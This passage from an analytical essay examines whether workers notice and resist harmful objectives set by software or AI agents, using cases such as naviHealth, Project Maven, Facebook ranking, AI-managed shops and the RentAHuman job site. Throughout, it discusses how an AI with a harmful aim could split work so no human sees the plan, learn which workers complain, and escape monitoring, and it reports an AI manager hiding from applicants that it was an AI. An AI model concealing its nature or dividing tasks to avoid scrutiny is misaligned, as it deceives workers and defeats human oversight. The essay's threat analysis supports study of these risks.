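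Some of Google's own employees objected when they found out about the project. TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones* reports that more than 3,100 people signed a petition to the chief executive and several employees resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew its work on Maven. Pleskow said he had not heard of any ethical concerns from the labellers, even after the project became public.

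The contrast suggests that knowing the purpose matters, but the two groups differed in other ways. Google's employees were probably better paid and could more easily find other jobs, and they could organise with colleagues. Labellers in Venezuela or Indonesia may not have seen the news, or may not have connected it to their own work. Google employees may also have less influence now. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) judges that they have limited leverage over a new Pentagon AI contract.

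Workers can wonder what their work is for and be unable to find out. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes Ismail, a Somali refugee in a Kenyan camp who transcribed recordings for Appen, an Australian data company that received military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Ismail and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for. The recordings were short and unconnected. One might be of someone in a market, and the next of someone talking about security in a city. The platform hid even the project manager's name.

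The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's recordings went to the military either. A former Appen employee who managed Somali transcribers knew that some projects were military, but even he could not get answers about one that made him uncomfortable. An employer with a harmful aim could deliberately split up work this way, which is a particular concern with jobs that AI agents post.

### Political parties and Facebook's ranking

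The third case concerns people who worked for attention rather than pay. In January 2018 Facebook changed the software that ranks posts in its users' feeds. The company said it wanted more meaningful contact between friends and family. As a proxy for this, it gave each post points for the reactions it was likely to get, with a substantial comment counting for 30 times as much as a like.

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to give more weight to comments, which angry posts tend to attract. Political parties in Europe complained to the company about the change, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported on in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. According to Facebook's researchers, many parties, including some that had become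 much more negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

Competition can explain why the parties objected to the incentive but still followed it. Suppose two parties each reach 100,000 people with positive posts. If one turns negative, it reaches 150,000 and its rival reaches 70,000. If the rival then turns negative too, both reach 100,000 again, but the debate is nastier. Both would prefer the original situation, but a party that stayed positive alone would lose reach.

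A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, told the newspaper that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This responds to the charge that Facebook created polarisation, but the parties had claimed only that the ranking influenced what they posted. There is also reason to treat their claim with some caution, because a party that wants to attack its opponents has a reason to blame the software. Researchers could test the claim by counting the parties' negative posts before and after the change, both on Facebook and on a platform whose ranking stayed the same.

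Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook later adjusted the ranking for political and health posts, but that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted wider changes that might reduce interaction between users.

### Where each group got stuck

| Group | Noticed a possible harm | Refused | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| naviHealth case managers | Yes, in individual patients | Some asked for longer stays, mostly without success | To supervisors from 2021, and later to STAT |
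| Maven labellers | No known case | No known case | No known case |
| Google employees | Yes, once they learned of the project | Several resigned | In a petition to the chief executive |
| Political parties | Yes, in their own posts | No, some posted more negative material | To Facebook |

In the naviHealth and Facebook cases, people inside each company understood the objections well enough to write them down or discuss them. But shorter stays saved UnitedHealth money, and Facebook wanted more comments. As the economic model of unmeasured care predicts, an employer that loses little from a harm has little reason to reduce the incentive behind it. Legal protection for people who override software might have made it safer for case managers to object, but would not have given UnitedHealth a reason to agree.

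Individual refusal had little effect because someone else could usually overrule or offset it. A company doctor could reject a case manager's request for more time, and a party that stayed positive would lose attention to its rivals. The Google employees got further by acting together, and they had skills that the company needed. Their resignations fit the prediction that objectors leave. Lynch's account of her last months at naviHealth also fits it, although she was fired and spoke to reporters afterwards.

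A company run by an AI with a harmful aim would have just as little reason to act on internal complaints, and complaints would also show the AI which workers were likely to cause trouble. Workers would therefore need a way to reach outsiders with power over the organisation, as naviHealth's staff did when they went to STAT.

### The cases nobody hears about

All three cases became public because someone passed information to reporters. The Intercept obtained emails about Project Maven, and a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, copied the documents behind the Wall Street Journal's reporting. STAT relied on internal sources and company documents, and tips from employees led to its final article, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

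This kind of selection makes speaking out look more common than it is. Suppose 100 companies set harmful targets. Nobody notices the harm at 40 companies, employees notice but keep quiet or complain only to a supervisor at 50, and somebody contacts a reporter at ten. One company in ten has a whistleblower, but the public would hear about only those ten companies and might conclude that harmful targets usually produce whistleblowers.

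The Maven case became public even though the labellers noticed nothing, because other people on the project knew its purpose and their emails reached a reporter. If an AI divided up the work and no human knew the whole plan, there might be no such emails to leak.

Selection also affects what we know about naviHealth. STAT interviewed five former employees for its July 2023 article and three for its November article. UnitedHealth has told the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota that thousands of current and former employees took part in decisions to end payment. Some of the others may have agreed with the target or seen no harm in it. Others may have feared professional or legal consequences, as STAT's anonymous sources did, and kept quiet. We can't tell from the articles how many people were in each group.

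The most quoted number from the lawsuit has the same weakness. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) attributes the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the families' complaint, where it refers to the share of appealed denials that patients overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Those appeals would establish very little about the other 9,980 denials, because patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a relative who can spend days on the phone.

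The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce staff records, which could be much less selective because they should include coordinators who never complained. If the records become public, a researcher could check whether coordinators who missed the target were more likely to lose pay or their jobs than those who met it.

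## AI agents that hire and direct people

At naviHealth, people chose and enforced the target. At Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna hired the staff and wrote their handbook, and it sends them instructions during the day. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 as an experiment.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

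Luna advertised the jobs online and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It told some applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That may be true, but the applicants it would deter are the ones who most needed to know before accepting, since turning down an offer is easier than quitting a job.

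Luna has little power over the people it hired. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and reviews serious decisions. It says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, the clerks' jobs don't depend on the shop's profit either. A clerk who ignores Luna therefore risks much less than a courier who turns down offers or a case manager who misses a target, so the clerks' behaviour is a poor guide to how people would treat an AI that controlled their income.

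### A dismissal, after a reminder

Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded only six of these, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. According to The Hustle, Luna usually replied "no worries" to employees who were late.

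Andon Labs says the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on a TIME article. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee themselves. Luna had advised them to handle the dismissal in a conversation.

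In a blog post on 14 August, Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The company also admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision. That seems fair, since a manager asked whether someone is really the right fit can usually guess the answer the questioner has in mind.

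Andon Labs then replayed the situation with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the employee, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. (Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 according to The Star, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to The Next Web.) But this was an easy case, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would have acted much sooner. The company could learn more, at little cost and without risking anyone's job, by changing the employee's record and rerunning the test. For example, the record could show someone who was always on time but had refused three times to tell customers that a faulty lamp was safe. If the advanced models recommended dismissing that person too, a conscientious worker would have reason to worry about working for one.

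Petersson doesn't think the trial showed an AI to be harsher than a human manager, but he told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". Staff can't count on Luna's leniency, because it came partly from a lost document and a new model could behave quite differently. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen in the shop listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2.

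### What the clerks ignored and obeyed

One of the clerks, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

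The employee who lost their job ignored Luna too. According to Barmann, the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going out to a store, and Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Felix disobeyed Luna to keep an eye on the shop, while his colleague got into trouble partly for leaving it. A researcher who only counted ignored instructions would record both cases the same way, but in a shop this small, researchers can ask people why they did it.

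The clerks follow the rule that customers must pay through Luna. A reporter from SFGate tried to buy a soft drink from Felix, who sent him to a telephone, where Luna misheard the brand name and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorised to take cash or a card, so the visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

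The clerks presumably thought these rules were silly, and breaking them would have harmed nobody. But ignoring a message takes no effort, whereas selling a mug without the payment system means finding another way to take the money and account for it. An AI might get more obedience by controlling the payment system than by giving orders.

Staff opinions of Luna vary. In August an employee who had worked there since the opening told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with. Luna's failure to make money bothered him more. Ynetnews, however, reported that employees described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". The shop had only three employees before the dismissal, so neither view can represent workers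 in general.

He worried about profit even though his pay didn't depend on it. He may have feared that the experiment would end, or he may have wanted the shop to do well. Either way, he had adopted Luna's objective without a bonus or a threat. That would be welcome in an ordinary shop, but less so if the objective were harmful.

None of these reports describes a clerk objecting to something Luna did to a customer or anyone else outside the shop. The closest cases concern the staff. The Hustle mentions that Luna nearly broke labour laws, and an April headline in SFist, which published Barmann's article, said Luna was paying female employees less. Knowing who spotted these problems would be useful, because a clerk would have to compare wages with colleagues to discover a pay gap, while the lab could see everyone's pay.

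### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the baristas. Mona arranged utilities and permits efficiently, according to PC Gamer, but was much worse at ordering food. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly, Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes both incidents from Andon Labs' account.

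The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they called the "Hall of Shame". The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves among the purchases. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once its earlier orders no longer fit, Mona has no record of them.

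In a sense, the baristas showed all the capacities that independent judgment needs. They noticed the mistakes, refused to put eggs in the oven, and told both Mona and the public. But it was easier for them because they knew what a café needs and could see the mistakes in the deliveries. They also had nothing to fear from Mona, whereas naviHealth would be unlikely to let its case managers display the company's worst decisions in reception.

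More importantly, Mona's mistakes hindered its goal. A café makes more money if it doesn't buy eggs it can't cook, so the baristas were helping Mona when they corrected it. They never had to decide whether to oppose its goal. The same corrections might well help an agent with a harmful goal, and if that agent were better at ordering, the staff would have less reason to look closely at anything it did.

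One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the Associated Press that "all the workers are pretty much safe" from replacement, and that the "middle bosses" should worry. He may be right about the café, but a middle manager is also someone baristas can complain to, and may know things about the business that they don't. Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which is easier for them to take lightly when someone else guarantees their wages.

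Other AI employers may not have a research lab overseeing them. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its system that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, banking and a phone. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Users will have to decide how much of the agents' work to check, and a small business has less reason than a research lab to review every dismissal.

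### Jobs on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. The median job paid $25 per worker. One agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Another, called Clawdia, posted a job for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink.

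Of the 303 jobs, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a form on the website. This doesn't prove that AI agents were behind them, because a person can use the same channels or approve each job that an agent drafts. Mehta and Deshkumar also found other signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for most people to type, but a simple script could do it without AI. Software can also operate the website like a human visitor, so the share of automated posts may be higher than a third, though the share that AI agents posted on their own initiative could be much lower.

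The researchers also looked for abuse, including fraud, impersonation and fake social media activity. They wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging jobs that moved payment or contact off the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs (17.2%), and the researchers judged only one a false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same jobs by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The paper's categories of abuse also add up to only 35 jobs, or about 12%.

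For some of the jobs counted, it is hard to judge whether the purpose was harmless. Clawdia's errand with the cold drink could have been a joke between friends or a way to check where somebody was, and the person carrying the drink would have no way to tell. In several other jobs, workers had to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address that fed it straight into software. The client could have wanted the hours to update a map or to plan a break-in.

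The workers couldn't reliably learn from the site who was hiring them, or even whether the client was a person, either. Its records listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including every job posted through a programmatic channel. Posters could also change their names, and one account used three, including "Claude". Like the people who labelled images for Project Maven, these workers saw a small task but not its purpose.

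### Thousands of applications, few hires

The paper gives the total number of applications for the 303 jobs as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. Even the smaller figure is large, but it does not by itself show that people will do anything an AI pays them to do. One fraudulent job attracted 87 applications from 841 views.

Applying takes a minute and doesn't commit the applicant to doing the job. Some applicants may not have read the description, and others may have wanted to ask a question or planned to refuse if the job turned out to be dishonest. One of the researchers applied for a social media job, did the small task it required and submitted proof, but was never accepted or paid.

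Very few people were hired. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of the jobs were filled or partly filled, but this can't be right, because they list only 85 of the 303 as assigned, completed or partly filled. Many jobs had room for several workers, and by the researchers' count, workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4%. (A table in the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8%, which doesn't match these counts either.) The study therefore contains almost no evidence of what workers agreed to do, and is mainly useful as a record of what clients asked for.

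The RentAHuman study also gives no reason to think that AI clients are worse than human ones. Mehta and Deshkumar cite 2011 research by Marti Motoyama and colleagues, who found that about 30% of the jobs people posted on the freelancing site Freelancer.com involved abuse of online services. The lower figure on RentAHuman doesn't show that AI clients are more honest, because the two studies defined abuse differently and most of the RentAHuman jobs came through the ordinary website. RentAHuman was also only two weeks old, and more than half of the jobs dated from its first five days, when many posters were probably trying it out.

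An AI agent could make it easier to divide up a dishonest project. A human fraudster who needs 50 people to do one small task each has to write 50 messages and keep track of the replies, and may find it simpler to recruit two accomplices who know the plan. An agent can easily coordinate all 50 people, so it doesn't need anyone who knows the plan.

### A trial with the purpose hidden

Researchers could use a site like RentAHuman to test how much a task's purpose and the client's identity affect whether people accept the work. They would offer people a job phoning shops to ask when they close. Half would also read that the client planned to post false closing times online to drive away the shops' customers. Within each half, some would read that the client was an AI agent and others that it was a person. The calls would go to the researchers' own staff, and everyone would be paid, including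 those who refused.

Suppose 70% of people took the job when they saw only the task, and 20% took it when they knew the purpose. Hiding the purpose would then have led half of the people to accept a job they would otherwise have refused. If the figures were the same for human and AI clients, requiring clients to state a job's purpose would make more sense than requiring them to disclose whether they are an AI. If many people refused to work for an AI even when the task looked harmless, that disclosure would be worth requiring too.

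The researchers could also let some workers learn the purpose halfway through, from a message that appears to have been sent to them by mistake. By then the workers would have done some of the work and be expecting their pay, much more like someone who gradually realises what their job is for. The researchers could add a button for reporting the client, to measure how many of those who stopped also told somebody, and vary whether the report went to the site's human staff or to the agent that had hired them.

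## When workers may override the software, and what protects them

Felix, the clerk at Andon Market, can ignore some of Luna's requests because a research lab guarantees his job. Most workers would need a company rule or a law to protect them if they did the same. Employers have a fair reason to oppose such protection if overriding software usually makes things worse, as it did in several field studies, at least by the employer's own measure.

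### What workers knew that the software didn't

Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, follow an algorithm's instructions on which items go in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer when they did.

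Sun and colleagues give two reasons for these departures. Sometimes a packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. She might see, for example, that a winter coat will fold flat and fit into a smaller box. In other cases she can't or doesn't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, and perhaps takes a bigger box to avoid working out how everything fits.

The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm cut the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

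This trial shows that an employer can reduce disobedience by predicting it, without persuading or threatening anyone. That is harmless when the disagreement is about cardboard boxes, but a company could use the same method to predict which employees would refuse a dishonest task. The trial tested the algorithm, so it doesn't show how often the packers were right.

Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires than managers who followed it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that scored them green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. New staff stayed longer after the firms introduced the test, so the scores contained useful information.

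For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every higher-scoring applicant who went unhired. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Say five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has made three exceptions, because three greens went unhired. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average in the study was 22%.

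Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed about 6% less time, even compared with hires by other managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. This suggests that managers sometimes made exceptions when they didn't know anything the test had missed.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

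The firms did not randomly give some managers more freedom than others. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would look as if they had overruled the test. The result held, however, when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

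Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

Overrides seem to help most when the software has little information. In *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers at a large retailer improved on the software's forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were unusually uncertain. Their changes could make forecasts worse when the managers were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

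But all these studies judge an override by the goal the software already served. The firms in the hiring study wanted people who would stay. A manager who thought the test was unfair to parents of young children, and hired some of them despite low scores, would look like a poor judge of applicants if they left early. Similarly, a naviHealth case manager who won a sick patient an extra week of care would have made her own figures worse.

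The finding that overrides often fail is a good reason to follow software that serves a sound objective. But it provides very little evidence about overrides people make because they think the objective is harmful. To judge those, a researcher would have to measure the harm separately, for example by counting how many patients went back to hospital.

### When the company was wrong about its own interest

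Sometimes a system doesn't even serve the company well. Many shops save on labour with just-in-time scheduling, adjusting staffing to expected demand at short notice. Saravanan Kesavan and co-authors tested an alternative at 28 Gap clothing stores in San Francisco and Chicago. Over nine months in 2015 and 2016, randomly chosen stores gave staff more predictable schedules.

Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that productivity rose 5.1%, because sales rose 3.3% and the stores used 1.8% less labour. It attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. Short-notice schedules had presumably looked cheap because the hours they save are easier to count than the sales they lose.

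The trial probably understates the full benefit because the comparison stores also had two of the practices. Williams, Lambert and colleagues report that Gap decided after a pilot to introduce those two in all its US stores.

It also tested a policy that head office had approved, not overrides by individual managers. A store manager who had tried the same thing on her own would have had to defend it for months before she could point to sales figures in its support. She also couldn't have known whether a rise in her store's sales came from the schedules or from a good season.

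### Taking over from an AI agent

In August 2024 Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 remote freelance customer service workers to test how well people step in when an AI agent fails. The company randomly chose some of them to supervise an agent that answered standard queries while they kept handling other chats themselves. They could take over from the agent at any time. Monitoring software also transferred chats to them when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem the agent couldn't solve.

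Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers without the agent handled from the start:

| What happened | Chats | Length | Customers who came back with the same issue | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
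| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers rescued the chats with technical problems because they could solve what the agent couldn't, though it took them longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers and seemed to try less hard, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think timing was the main reason. The software usually detected frustration late in a chat, when workers may have felt it was beyond saving. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative tended to do so earlier.

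This explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Every customer in the second row was frustrated, while many of those in the matched chats must have been calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a low rating no matter who served them. Alibaba could test the explanation by randomly varying how soon the software alerts the worker.

Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats the agent couldn't handle, but their pay for the agent's chats depended only on the number of chats. This gave them a reason to put less care into the agent's chats overall, as the model of measured work and unpaid care would predict, but it doesn't explain why they tried harder with technical problems than with frustrated customers. Ratings for the chats they handled themselves rose by 0.09 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the attention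 the agent had freed.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to harmful objectives. Customers were unhappy with the chats that the software didn't flag and supervisors didn't take over, even though their problems were no more likely to recur. If an AI's objective were harmful, its monitoring software would be even less likely to alert anyone, because the AI would be working as intended.

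### Losing the skill or the will

People who rely on software for a long time may also lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help detect adenomas. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without.

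In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

This was an observational study, so it doesn't establish that the doctors had come to depend on the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have been more rushed in the later period, when the centres carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate, so something besides lost skill had probably changed. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then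 test both groups unaided.

Losing the skill to spot bad decisions is different from losing the willingness to object to them, though both lead to fewer overrides. At a hypothetical bank, staff notice 80 of every 100 bad loan decisions and object to 60. A few years after the bank introduces software, they object to only 20. If they still notice 80, they have become less willing to speak up. If they notice only 25, they have lost much of their ability to spot bad decisions but still object to about the same share of those they notice.

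Regular practice without the software could keep workers' skills up, but it wouldn't help a recruiting director who already sees the problem with the software's choice and feels he would have to defend any other. He needs his employer, or the law, to make objecting safer. To find out whether its staff can't spot bad decisions or don't feel safe objecting to them, a bank could ask them to mark bad decisions in an anonymous exercise, then compare the results with how often they override the software at work.

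The Polish study also concerns a demanding visual skill, whereas a driver doesn't need practice to see that a passenger is frightened. But a loan officer who hasn't assessed a borrower herself for five years might well find it harder to recognise an unfair refusal.

### When reviewers agree with the software

Many companies and laws rely on a person to check what software decides. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that these checks often achieve less than people expect. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The report cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate.

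Automation bias can affect decisions about people's freedom too. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated how likely a suspect was to reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS says that in practice they frequently followed the program. They may have agreed with it for good reasons, so this doesn't show that they were wrong. A researcher could test this by asking officers to record a decision before they saw the rating.

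Reviewers may also be afraid to object, since they could be blamed if the software turns out to be right. Others have no power to change anything. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the regulator used the algorithm.

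Who makes the initial decision may explain why some reviewers defer to software too much while the hiring managers overrode a useful test too often. The managers were used to choosing staff themselves and received the test scores as advice. A reviewer usually starts with a decision the software has already made and has to find a reason to reverse it.

Both groups also have trouble learning from experience. A manager who hires a yellow applicant never finds out how long the green one would have stayed. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite theoretical work by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan showing that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. In Qi and Wang's own model, people who overrate an AI put in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined result worse. This result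 is mathematical and has not been observed in the field, but it gives a reason to doubt that better software will make human review more reliable.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects certain people who override software. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. Under Article 10, these overseers must have the "competence, training and authority" that the job requires, "including for overriding automated decisions". They also "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this job.

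That protection addresses a real problem, since managers in the laboratory experiment described earlier paid people less for departing from an AI's advice, even when those people were right. "Other adverse treatment" should cover a smaller bonus, although an overseer might struggle to prove why her bonus was smaller.

Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This could become a formality, because the directive requires "sufficient human resources" without giving a number. A reviewer who had to check 240 suspensions in an eight-hour day would have two minutes for each.

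Drivers and couriers have different rights. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a contact person with the authority to discuss it. They can also ask the platform to review important decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The platform may not dismiss anyone for using these rights. If a worker shows a court facts that suggest it did, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal.

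These rules would help a worker with a grievance about her own treatment much more than one who is worried about somebody else:

| Situation | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| An appointed overseer reverses an automated suspension | Article 10 protects her from dismissal and discipline |
| A courier asks for a review of her own suspension | She must get a written answer, and the platform may not punish her for asking |
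| A courier complains that a bonus encourages dangerous driving | The platform may not punish her for complaining, but doesn't have to change the bonus unless it breaks another rule |
| A courier refuses a delivery because it would harm a customer | The directive gives her no express right to refuse |

The third case is the least certain, because Article 22 protects workers from the consequences of "a complaint lodged with the digital labour platform", and a court might not apply this to a complaint about harm to the public. A bonus that led couriers to ride dangerously could also break Article 12, which forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put workers' safety at risk, but there is no such protection for customers' safety. Platforms must evaluate their automated decisions at least every two years, but the evaluation covers the effects on people who work for them.

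The directive may do more to help workers notice problems. Platforms must provide a way for workers to contact each other privately, and must not monitor what they write. They must also consult workers' representatives about major changes to their automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to advise the representatives. Couriers who compare jobs privately might spot a pattern that none of them could see alone, and would find it easier to organise a joint refusal.

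### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive.

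Eight of the other countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). In September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government to present a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

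The delay matters because workers generally can't rely on a directive in a dispute with a private company until their country passes its own law. There is also no evidence yet on whether the rule about overseers changes anyone's behaviour. Researchers could use the staggered start to study this by comparing how often human reviewers reverse suspensions in countries that met the deadline and in those that didn't, before and after each law takes effect.

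Older laws already offer some protection. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Such software can punish strikers without a manager deciding to do so.

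Platform workers have good reason to fear losing their accounts. Nearly a third of those Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. Drivers in a dozen countries told the organisation they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. People who take a dangerous job for fear of losing their account may well do the same when the danger is to somebody else.

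### Rules for ordinary jobs

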